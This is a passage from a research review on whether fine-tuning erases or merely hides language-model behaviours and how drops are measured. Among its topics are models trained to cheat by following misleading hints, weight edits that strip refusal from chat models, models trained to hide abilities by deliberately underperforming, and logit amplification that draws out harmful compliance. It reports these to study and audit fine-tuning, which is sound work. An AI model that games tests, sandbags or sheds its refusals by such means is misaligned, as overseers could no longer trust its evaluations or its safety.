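Another test is to put the suppressed material into the prompt and measure how well the model predicts what comes next. Suppose a bilingual model has stopped writing French. If a French paragraph still helps it predict the English sentence that follows, the model still has knowledge of French and uses it, which a probe alone can't show. This result doesn't show that the model would write French again.

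Researchers can also retrain the model on the old behaviour and count the steps until it returns. If it returns much faster than a model without the behaviour can learn it, much of what the behaviour needs has probably survived. The choice of comparison model matters. A model trained only on English would learn French faster than a network with random weights, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the English model had retained some French. Slow relearning could mean that the information is gone, or that fine-tuning pushed the behaviour's probability so low that raising it takes many steps.

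### The wrapper view

The view that fine-tuning hides abilities without removing them draws heavily on *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024). They trained small transformers to count how often a given letter appears in a string. In the most informative case, 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining were for the letter a and 0.1% for b. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting a as before and adding one.

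The model seems to have used the shortcut, because it counted b well only in strings where the shortcut worked. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, chosen for their effect on counting a, the model could count a again and became worse at counting b. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues call the small added transformation a wrapper around the old ability.

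The result depends on a low learning rate (the size of each training step). It holds at a hundredth of the pretraining average, but at a tenth, the probe lost accuracy in the same setting. The relearning evidence is also weaker here than the word "wrapper" suggests. The fine-tuned model needed about 3,000 steps to count *a* perfectly again, while a model that had only ever learned to count *b* needed 4,500. When *b* had been more common in pretraining, recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

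A more realistic experiment used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists and then retrained them to write twists again. The table compares the two most strongly suppressed models with one that had no twists in its pretraining data, because all three wrote twists at the same rate before retraining.

| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
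|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models relearned faster, but the advantage was gone by 3,000 steps. The other four fine-tunes still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of stories, so they had less suppression to reverse. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only about 16 stories.

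### A grammar with half its rules deleted

These experiments do not show how long a hidden ability lasts if fine-tuning continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar in which they could check every rule the model used.

In the main version, the grammar has 24 symbols, and each symbol can expand into any of six pairs of lower-level symbols. The six pairs are synonyms for that symbol. Each symbol in the chosen pair expands in the same way, and after four rounds the result is a string of 16 tokens. No pair belongs to two symbols, so each string has only one possible parse.

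Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on strings from the reduced grammar. The deleted rules were absent from the new data, but the loss contained no special penalty for them.

The share of deleted rules in the model's own strings fell from one half to near zero at every level. Rules at the lowest level disappeared first and those at the top last. The time this took was roughly proportional to 3^(ℓ/2) for level ℓ, where 3 is the number of rules kept per symbol, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. The proposed explanation is that the first update is proportional to the gap between the probabilities in the new data and the model's own, as in the softmax update for SFT. Deleting a high-level rule changes the probability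 of any single token only slightly, so the update is smaller. The derivation assumes that the model's internal features and the update both stay constant, which is justified only for the lowest level. Why the formula also fits the higher levels is an open problem.

The researchers replaced a kept pair in a string with a deleted synonym and compared the model's activations on the two strings. The similarity was close to 1, meaning that the model represented both pairs as the same symbol. After the model stopped writing deleted rules, the similarity stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more training steps before it began to fall towards the level for two different symbols. A linear probe trained only on kept rules could also identify the symbols behind deleted ones.

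The model could also use the deleted rules. In one set of test strings, deleted rules appeared everywhere except on the path leading to the last token. The model predicted that token almost as well as the grammar allows, until the activations began to change. In another test, the model was given the first half of a string from the old grammar, including deleted rules, and wrote the second half. The second half usually fitted the first, but the model wrote it almost entirely with kept rules.

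### Why erasure takes longer than suppression

Luo and colleagues attribute the fast and slow changes to two kinds of movement in the weights. They trained with Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, regardless of the gradient's size.

If successive updates push a weight the same way, it moves a distance of about η × t in t steps. If the updates point in random directions, most of them cancel, and the typical distance is η × √t, as in a random walk. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is then

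- D / η under a steady push
- (D / η)² under random noise

Cutting the learning rate η to a tenth should therefore make suppression take 10 times as many steps and the loss of representations take 100 times as many. Experiments at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten matched this prediction. The curves for use of the deleted rule coincided with time rescaled by η, and the curves for the representations coincided with time rescaled by η².

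Luo and colleagues also removed the steady push against the deleted rules by changing the loss so that it ignored a wrong token once its logit was more than 8 below the highest one. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. The steady push therefore doesn't cause the decay. Random differences between batches keep moving the weights after the model has adapted, and nothing in the loss preserves a representation that the new data doesn't need.

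Pulling the weights back towards their starting values slowed the loss of the representations, and a strong enough pull prevented it, without delaying the suppression. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could make the representations disappear sooner.

### Relearning the rules, and a language

When the researchers retrained the model on the full grammar, rules at the upper three levels returned much faster than a new model could learn them, if retraining began before the representations decayed. A model fine-tuned for much longer had lost most of this advantage. These results come from a single random seed.

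The relearning time began to rise while the linear probe was still almost perfect, because continued fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable. At every stage, rules at the lowest level took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, since a new model learns them in very few steps. A researcher with only the relearning times might have concluded that fine-tuning erased these rules first.

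The same separation appears in a small bilingual model. Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on passages that mix English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its activations still distinguished coherent French sentences from ones with shuffled words until about step 100. Then this ability faded too. Retraining from step 100 restored French almost immediately, but from step 1,000 onwards it took nearly as long as teaching French to a model that had only seen English. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which share much less structure than English and French.

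A suppressed ability may not survive ordinary fine-tuning. In the bilingual experiment, most of the French was gone after a thousand steps, which is not a long training run. A large model may have more room to preserve unused knowledge, but there is little evidence on this. Luo and colleagues found the two timescales only in limited cases when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to avoid certain code formats.

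### Forgetting that reverses itself

In spurious forgetting, a model appears to lose knowledge that it still stores. That knowledge can even reappear while training continues on new data alone. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

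Recall of the facts about group A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, even though no one from group A appeared in the training data, then declined slowly and permanently. Recall for group B stayed mostly intact. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly for both groups without collapsing.

A much simpler model shows how this can happen. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which stands for the answer. The key is

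k = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e

where μ is a unit vector that all the keys share, e is a random unit vector specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared part would be wording such as "The hometown of" and the specific part the person's name. A weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state h, a normalization step rescales h to a fixed length, and a second matrix and a softmax turn the result into probabilities for the answers.

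A training step on a new fact moves the hidden state of every fact with a similar key. Because the specific parts of two keys are almost at right angles, the overlap between any two keys is close to α. Every old hidden state therefore moves at about the same rate,

dh/dt = −α × (average error on the new facts)

where the error is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. All the new answers lie in the same half, so the errors agree, and the whole set of old states shifts towards that half. A fact about group A then loses to the new answers, though its position relative to the other old facts hardly changes. Even at the bottom of the collapse, most facts about group A still rank their correct answer first within their own half.

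The recovery depends on normalization. Let s be the size of the common shift and σ the size of the part of a hidden state that is specific to its fact. Since the total length is fixed, a larger shift leaves less room for the specific part. With σ = 1 and s = 3, for example, the specific part shrinks from the full length of the state to 1/√10, or about 32% of it. The shift changes at a rate of

ds/dt = α√d × σ × (σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

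where d is the number of dimensions, and γ_sh and γ_ind measure how much the shared and specific parts favour the correct answers to the new questions. Early on, the specific parts for new people point to wrong answers, so γ_ind is negative and the shift grows. The shared part soon moves the predictions into the correct half and can then help no further, so γ_sh drops to about zero. Once the model has learned the individual answers, γ_ind turns positive, the shift starts to drown out correct information, and training reduces it again. This uncovers the old facts along with the new ones.

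The later erosion comes from changes specific to each fact, which build up throughout training. Every ingredient of the model is necessary. Without normalization, the collapse is permanent. If the keys have little in common or the new answers are spread over both halves, only gradual forgetting occurs.

Palit and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both describe a fast loss of access followed by slow damage, but they explain the damage differently. In the grammar, the damage comes from random noise, whereas in the associative memory each old fact drifts towards the answers of the new facts whose keys most resemble its own. The accounts are compatible because the reduced grammar gave the model nothing new to learn, while the biographies contained many new facts.

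### Removing one direction from each update

If a common shift hides the old facts, subtracting it should reveal them. For the transformer trained on biographies, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in the logits over all group A facts about the same attribute, then subtracted that average from the logits for each fact. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow erosion. This is strong evidence that the facts had survived, because the correction for each attribute was the same for everyone in the group and so couldn't have supplied any one person's answer.

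Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on facts that it answered correctly before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on either facts about invented people, with randomly chosen attributes, or the manufacturers of real products. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to an old fact. Recall of the old facts dropped in both cases but recovered only with the invented people. They suggest that the common shift stays useful for products, so training never reverses it, because a product's type helps predict its maker. For example, a car model is likely to come from a carmaker.

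Averaging over a language model's facts is hard because its prompts vary, so the researchers edited the weights instead. The change in any weight matrix is a sum of components, each acting along a single direction and ranked by its singular value, or strength. Removing the strongest component from the change in each matrix restored most of the old facts for both kinds of new fact, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts somewhat. Still, once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new facts.

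The repair by Abro and Tahir does almost the opposite. It keeps the strongest components of each weight change and removes the many weak ones, on the theory that these are noise from training on small batches. For a square matrix, it removes components with singular values below about 2.9 times the median. Across 30 cases where fine-tuning had lowered a benchmark score by at least 3 points, the repair recovered 81% of the drop on average, and the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the task they had trained on.

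The two repairs may work on different kinds of damage. Palit and colleagues chose new facts whose answers all pull the model towards one region, which should concentrate the damage in a single strong direction. Damage from accumulated noise, as in the grammar experiment, would be spread over many weak directions. Neither repair is a safe default, because the strongest direction in an ordinary fine-tune may carry the new skill.

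### Replaying earlier data

Replay means mixing earlier data into the new training. It acts on the problem directly, since the loss then has a term for what the model could already do:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replayed data

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that replaying earlier training data nearly eliminates forgetting, and that a language model can write substitute data itself before fine-tuning starts. In a toy experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training it forgot each task completely while learning the next ones, but with self-generated examples it retained all four.

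The best replay loss was a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the replayed text close to those of the starting model. Unlike the usual KL penalty in RL, it applies to text outside the new task. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, the penalty almost entirely kept scores from falling on three tests of science and general knowledge. It worked equally well whether the replayed text was written by Llama or came from OLMo 3's pretraining data. Replacing the penalty with training to imitate the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because that text was new to Llama.

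Replay can't help much when a model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which for their 6-million-parameter model is at most about 3 megabytes. They trained one version on 20 tokens per parameter and another on about 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with replay. The first learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. A strong replay penalty stopped similar overtrained models from reaching the target level of Spanish.

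A low learning rate also reduced forgetting, but it required proportionally more steps. The reduction is consistent with the random-walk argument, in which noise moves the weights a distance proportional to √η for the same total progress, η × t. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore reduces the drift to about a third. With replay, the models could train quickly at a high learning rate and still forget little.

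Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million parameters, and they measured knowledge and skills, not behaviours such as refusal. Llama's self-generated text resembled web pages, research abstracts and code. If such text rarely includes harmful requests, a penalty computed on it may do little to keep a model refusing them.

### How often deliberately suppressed behaviours return

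Deliberate suppression also tests whether a behaviour can remain in a model after it stops appearing. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* used models trained to cheat by following a hint that points to a wrong answer. The exploit rate is how often a model gives that wrong answer when the hint is present, counting only questions it gets right without the hint. For GPT-OSS-20B, the cheating training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. SFT on honest answers then cut it to 5.9%, and a new RL method, PEARL, to 2.0%.

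A low exploit rate can be misleading, because a model that has stopped following hints may also have stopped answering correctly. Gradient ascent reduced Qwen3-4B's exploit rate from 71.9% to 0.6%, but the model's accuracy on questions with a hint also fell, to 0.7%.

The researchers then trained the repaired models further, either on the original cheating data or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The unrelated examples are a better test of whether the cheating survived the repair, because the cheating data could teach any model to cheat. Suppression by SFT was often shallow and easy to reverse. PEARL, which trains the model to recover from the middle of a bad response as well as to start a good one, was the most durable method in most settings. For Qwen3-4B, however, SFT held up better against a large amount of new cheating data.

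Refusal can return after suppression in the same way. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five chat models to suppress refusal, which lowered the average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then trained the edited models with ordinary SFT on a general instruction dataset in which only about 0.1% of responses were refusals. The average refusal rate rose to 61%, and every model regained at least 41 percentage points. On average, the suppression lost 69% of its effect. In separate runs with RL from a reward model trained on human preferences, it lost only 2%. The two sets of runs used different data and settings, so the gap doesn't show that RL undoes less of the suppression than SFT.

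Refusal came back after further training, even though that training restored on average only 0.4% of what the weight edit had removed. The models must have begun refusing through some other mechanism, possibly in parts of the network that the edit had not changed. A developer who checked only whether the edit was intact would not have noticed that refusal had returned.

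## How a drop is detected

A missing behaviour leaves nothing in the transcripts to notice, so researchers usually find a drop only if they measured the behaviour before training. Even then, they can miss a drop in a rare behaviour, because measuring it takes many samples. They can also mistake an unreliable judge's errors or general damage to the model for a drop.

### Sample sizes

If a model shows a behaviour at rate p, the chance that n independent prompts produce no instance of it is

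(1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of responses, a test of 300 prompts will miss it about 5% of the time. A test that finds nothing therefore gives only an upper limit on the rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is about 3/n, where n is the number of responses sampled. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that found no misgrading in 2,800 responses sampled from a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. That result is compatible with any rate up to about 0.11%.

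Comparing two models takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent prompts for each model. For a fall from 2% to 1%, that is about 2,300 prompts per model.

A rise in a rare behaviour is easier to detect than a fall because it can be much larger. A behaviour with a 1% rate can rise by 99 percentage points but fall by only one. Detecting a rise from 1% to 10% takes roughly 100 prompts per model, while detecting a complete disappearance from 1% takes about 800. The reverse is true for common behaviours, so a fall in refusal from 99% to 90% is as easy to detect as a rise from 1% to 10%.

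Repeated responses to the same prompt give less information than responses to new prompts. If K responses to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of responses is the actual number divided by 1 + (K − 1)ρ. EMERGE uses about 400 prompts per behaviour and takes 10 responses to each free-form prompt, or about 4,000 in all. If ρ were 0.5, these would give about as much information as 730 independent responses. Testing both models on the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision, because differences between prompts partly cancel.

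### The probability of a fixed response

Instead of sampling, a researcher can also calculate the probability that the model assigns to a response someone has already written. A fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 is a change of −2.3 in log-probability, and measuring it takes only one pass through each model. EMERGE includes three versions of this test. The first compares the average log-probability per token of a good and a bad response, the second compares the probabilities of the letters of multiple-choice options, and the third compares the probabilities of possible next tokens after a partial response that could continue either way. Domingues and colleagues used none of them for their own results, which come from sampled text.

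These measures are seriously limited because a fixed response is only one of many that show the behaviour. Training can move probability to a different wording, as when "Yes" lost probability to other spellings. The probability of one exact response is also too small to serve as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs. A 20-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of about 2 in a billion.

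Comparing the log-probabilities of a good response and a bad one can also hide a fall in both, as the DPO margin does. The weakness of the next-token test is that it measures what the model does after an opening it might never write itself. Log-probabilities are therefore most useful for choosing which rare behaviours to test with a large sample.

### Fixing the prompts and the judge

Researchers need to test the starting model and the fine-tuned model with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge, because a change in any of these can look like a change in behaviour. EMERGE removes prompts on the same subject as the training data from both models' results, so both rates come from the same questions.

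Judge errors matter most when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of real instances and wrongly flags 5% of other responses. If the true rate falls from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 6.5% to 5.75%, because most flagged responses are false positives. Detecting this smaller fall takes about 16,000 prompts per model, compared with 2,300 for a perfect judge. A program that checks for an exact error, such as an unsafe line of code, avoids much of this problem, but few behaviours are so easy to define.

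Two judges can agree with each other and still share the same mistakes, so hand-checking a sample of their verdicts is the way to find out whether they do. In EMERGE, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini agreed with each other at a Cohen's κ of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with a human annotator averaged only about 0.6. The gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of responses and the human comparison had only about 22 responses per behaviour.

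### What the control fine-tunes show

The next step is to train a matched control. EMERGE has 104 control fine-tunes, one for each combination of eight models and thirteen training sets. It reports shifts on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase in bad behaviour. The controls had a mean shift of −0.023 across behaviours, with a standard deviation of 0.063, while the fine-tunes on bad responses had a mean shift of 0.233.

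The controls' average shift is close to zero, but deception shifted by −0.114. The starting models deceived in 40% to 70% of scored responses, so this is a fall of roughly 5 percentage points. Honesty training that lowered deception by the same amount would have done no more than training on ordinary good answers about other subjects. However, the controls' responses demonstrate good behaviour, so the drop may come from those demonstrations rather than from fine-tuning itself.

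Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code is a clear outlier among the controls. It shifted by 0.275, nearly five standard deviations above the controls' mean, and no other control exceeded 0.090. The other control datasets reuse their counterparts' prompts, but the secure-code dataset shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code dataset. Domingues and colleagues suggest that part of the shift may come from training on code in general. It could also reflect chance variation between training runs, since each fine-tune was run only once.

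Among 104 controls, this one raises the mean by only 0.003, but it could change the conclusion of a study that used it as the only control. Suppose that training on insecure code shifted Ministral by 0.565, its average shift over all thirteen bad datasets. Subtracting a typical control leaves an effect of about 0.59, but subtracting the outlier leaves 0.29, so the researcher would attribute about half of the change to ordinary training on code. In a study of suppression, a fine-tune that left the unwanted behaviours unchanged would score 0.275 below this control and would seem to have suppressed them. Comparing the fine-tune with the starting model as well would show no decrease.

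The choice of control also determines what the comparison tests. Comparing a model fine-tuned on insecure code with one fine-tuned on secure code tests the effect of the code itself. In a second control dataset, the user asks for the same insecure code for an explicitly educational purpose, so comparing against it tests the effect of the apparent intent behind the code.

### Testing with and without the trigger

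Some behaviours depend on a trigger, which is a feature of the prompt that brings them out. Wang and colleagues, in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as recommending more aggressive treatment for young patients. They tested the models on two sets of case descriptions that differed only in whether the trigger appeared. If the biased answer becomes more common in both sets, the model has learned to give it more often whether or not the trigger appears.

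If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after training, researchers should also check whether it refuses fewer harmless ones. If both rates fall, that would suggest the model has become less likely to refuse requests in general, while a fall only on harmful requests would point to a more specific change. This test works only if the starting model refuses some harmless requests, because a rate of zero cannot fall.

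A behaviour may also become less frequent on ordinary prompts but remain intact under a trigger. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempts to remove broad misbehaviour produced models that passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved in certain contexts. A researcher who suspects suppression should therefore test the model on the prompts most likely to bring the behaviour back, including ones that resemble the training data.

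### When general damage looks like a specific change

The last step is to test capability and coherence. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, require answers of a single letter or word. Models that overfitted to these tasks began to answer the unsafe prompts with a single letter or word too, which made no sense as a reply.

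Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, marked many of these single-character replies as unsafe. As a model's output became less coherent, it appeared more harmful. A researcher who looked only at the safety score would have mistaken the loss of the ability to answer the question for a loss of safe behaviour.

The same replies can give different results depending on how they are scored. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 10. After fine-tuning, it refuses 40, answers 10 and replies to the other 50 with a single letter. The refusal rate falls from 90% to 40%, or to 80% if only coherent replies are counted. The rate of harmful answers stays at 10%, or rises to 60% if the judge marks single letters as unsafe. Reporting refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies separately avoids this confusion.

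The choice of judge mattered even without these incoherent replies. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with full-length answers, Llama Guard's harmfulness scores did not agree with a second judge's compliance scores. The two judges measure different things, because a model can comply by giving only safe, general information. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) recommends a second, independently trained judge that checks whether the response carries out the harmful request. Such a judge should be less likely to count a stray letter as harm.

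The results also depended on when the researchers stopped training. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes through the data and then improved. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for choosing the training settings and checkpoint that perform best on the intended task, since a developer would probably use that version. This makes comparisons less arbitrary, but a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test can keep rising while it loses the ability to write a sentence.

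EMERGE tests capability on science questions, school maths and instruction-following, and flags any model that loses more than 5 percentage points on average while its bad behaviour increases. A study of suppression would also need to flag capability losses that accompany a decrease in bad behaviour. Across EMERGE's fine-tunes, capability loss correlated only weakly with changes in hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, so it explains little of those changes.

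### Whether model organisms are "fried"

Model organisms, which researchers train to have an unusual behaviour, may be especially prone to general damage. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, compared several published sets with the models they were trained from. Most kept their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but followed instructions less well and predicted ordinary web text less accurately. Their preferences between outcomes also became less consistent.

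After one model was trained to defer to users, it used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%. When the researchers forced it to open a reasoning block, it still seemed able to reason effectively, so at least part of the drop was in its habit of starting to reason rather than its ability to reason.

One of the model's creators gave a simpler explanation in the comments. They had trained the model without reasoning, using a chat format that left out the reasoning markers, and this probably caused the problem. A matched control trained in the same format but without the deference data would test this explanation.

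Another commenter argued that most of the evidence for general damage is weak, because the losses on MMLU were small, predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, and a model trained to be poetic or humorous can be expected to follow precise instructions less closely. This is a fair objection to calling all of these models damaged. It is also a reason not to rely on one capability score, since a fall in instruction-following can be part of the intended behaviour in one model and a side effect in another.

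The note also reports that a group of Qwen models mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from their training documents in 15.2% of 18,584 responses, a problem that a behaviour rate would miss. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt. A judge that counts mentions of the trained behaviour could misclassify this leakage as the behaviour itself.

### How the training method changes what a model shows

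Two models with the same behaviour rate can give different audit results because of how researchers trained them. Wang and colleagues studied models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The original versions came from SFT on single-word answers, "yes" or "no". When an auditor asked one to explain its decision, it gave no explanation. The narrow output format is enough to account for this, though it could look like concealment or suppression of the ability to explain.

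They retrained 80 of these models with DPO on the same rules. The original versions had kept only 86% of the base model's chat-quality score, and their maths reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. Retraining recovered much of both losses. In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens, which translates activations into likely words, revealed more about the trained behaviour in models that had stayed closer to the original on general tests. This is a correlation in 1-billion-parameter models, but it suggests that damage can hide a behaviour from an auditor as well as look like a drop.

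In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled more closely for the strength of the behaviour. They used seven methods to train 61 models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed the quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference model's. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in only 0.14% of responses on average.

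The tools for examining the models' internals still gave very different results. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its success depended on the training method, the quirk and the original model. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed the relevant examples into the model's original DPO data, and much harder when a different model had learned the quirk by imitating another model's outputs. Like a failed probe, a tool's failure to find a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that training has erased it.

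### Comparing activations before and after training

If researchers don't know which behaviour has changed, they can start with the model's internals. They run the same text through the model before and after training and average the difference in activations at each position:

δ_j = average over texts of [h_after,j − h_before,j]

where h_j is the activation vector at position j. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the difference at the first few tokens of random text often contains a signal specific to the fine-tune. Researchers can translate δ into words, or add it to the activations while the model writes, which makes the output resemble the training data.

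The signal is strongest when the training data is narrow, and Szablewski and colleagues note that earlier work weakened it by mixing in unrelated text. The method is also better at identifying what the training was about than what it suppressed. A behaviour that appears only in response to harmful requests may not show up in an average over web pages. Computing the difference on prompts that used to elicit the behaviour would be a more direct test, but the researcher must already suspect which behaviour has declined.

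Another approach is to train a model to report its own changes. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one set of add-on weights that makes each copy describe its behaviour. They applied these weights to two models that another team had trained to hide abilities by deliberately performing badly. The models reported such behaviour in 33.0% of responses, versus 15.8% for models that did not hide abilities. The difference is a useful signal over many responses, but the reports did not identify the specific behaviours.

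A simpler method compares the two models at the output layer. *Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's over many texts and ranks the tokens by the difference to describe what the model learned in fine-tuning. The most negative differences mark the tokens whose logits fell most, so they could also help to find suppressed behaviour. However, a negative difference doesn't prove that a token became less likely, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparing log-probabilities avoids this problem.

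### Logit amplification

Small changes in probability are easier to see if researchers exaggerate them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by a company that studies the internals of AI models, generates text from the logits

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the two models' logits for the same text so far, and α is positive. The calculation repeats for each new token. If α is 1, for example, the amplified change is twice the real one.

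In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. About 1 in 10,000 responses to an unrelated question was harmful, but with amplification at α = 0.3, 1 in 30 was. In another test, OLMo 2 1B refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 samples before a stage of RL, but complied in 1 in 100 samples afterwards. Amplification made this drop in refusal detectable early. After only 5% of the RL training, the model still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied 1 time in 25.

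That result comes from one prompt and a very large α of 20. Strong enough amplification might make many models comply, so amplifying a matched control by the same amount would show whether the compliance was specific to this training. Goodfire also warns that the method reveals behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are, and that a large α makes the output less coherent.

### Running amplification in reverse

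Amplifying the change makes a suppressed behaviour even rarer, although it can bring out whatever replaced it. To bring out the suppressed behaviour itself, researchers can push in the opposite direction:

log p_s(u) = log p_before(u) + s × [log p_before(u) − log p_after(u)] − log Z

Here u is the next token and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting s to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the starting model. Positive values extrapolate past the starting model, away from the fine-tuned one.

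Suppose the behaviour depends on a single token, and training lowered that token's probability from 0.1% to 0.02%. This divides the token's odds by about five, so each equal step in the opposite direction multiplies them by about five. Three steps beyond the starting model, the token has a probability of about 11%, which is easy to measure with a few hundred samples.

Goodfire tested amplification only in the forward direction. Reichherzer and colleagues have since tested the reverse, using it to estimate the rates of failures that fine-tuning had made rare. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test instead. Two thousand samples from either the starting model or the fine-tuned one usually contained no failures, and measuring both rates directly took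 a few hundred thousand samples.

Their method, ALE, first samples at several values of s and uses the distance from the starting model, measured by KL, to choose a strength at which failures should be common but not yet near their maximum. This step needs no labels. In the example it chose s = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 responses failed, or about 12%. The method then estimates how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with s. For each failing response, it adds up

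d(y_t) − average of d

over the tokens y_t, where d is the difference in log-probability between the starting and fine-tuned models, and the average is over all the tokens that the amplified model could have written at that point. The mean of these sums over all failing responses is the slope.

A straight line with this slope leads back to the two models of interest:

P(s) ≈ P(4.5) × exp[(s − 4.5) × slope]

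With a hypothetical slope of 1.5, the failure rate would be about 0.014% for the starting model and 0.003% for the fine-tuned one. In tests on 41 targets, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of independent direct measurements. For fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B, the method worked for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, using up to about 1,000 labelled responses.

The line is less reliable for measuring the drop. It always gives the starting model a failure rate exp(slope) times that of the fine-tuned model, so any positive slope implies a drop, even though the slope comes from a model far beyond both. An error of up to a factor of three in each rate could also be larger than the drop a researcher wants to measure.

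Another estimate uses the same samples but does not assume a straight line. It weights each failing response by the ratio of its probability under the target model to its probability under the amplified model. This was more accurate for short expressions that could fail in only one way. For longer programs, the amplified model sometimes did not fail in all the ways the target model could, so the weighted estimate could be far off.

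Reverse amplification has passed a substantial test, but the test covered failures that the researchers had defined in advance and could recognise automatically. Good behaviours that training suppressed by accident are harder to find, because nobody knows beforehand what to count. Reversed samples could suggest candidates, which researchers would then need to measure in the usual way against the starting model and a control.

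## Whether a drop repeats across training runs

Even with enough prompts, a sound judge and a matched control, a measured drop describes only one fine-tuned model. If the researcher trains the same starting model on the same data again, the random choices during training will differ, so the drop may be larger, smaller or absent.

### Three sources of variation

The measured rate of a behaviour depends on sampling, because a model can respond differently each time it sees a prompt, and the test prompts are only a sample of those a user could send. It also depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of any added weights. Finally, it depends on the training data and recipe, which another researcher could reasonably have chosen differently.

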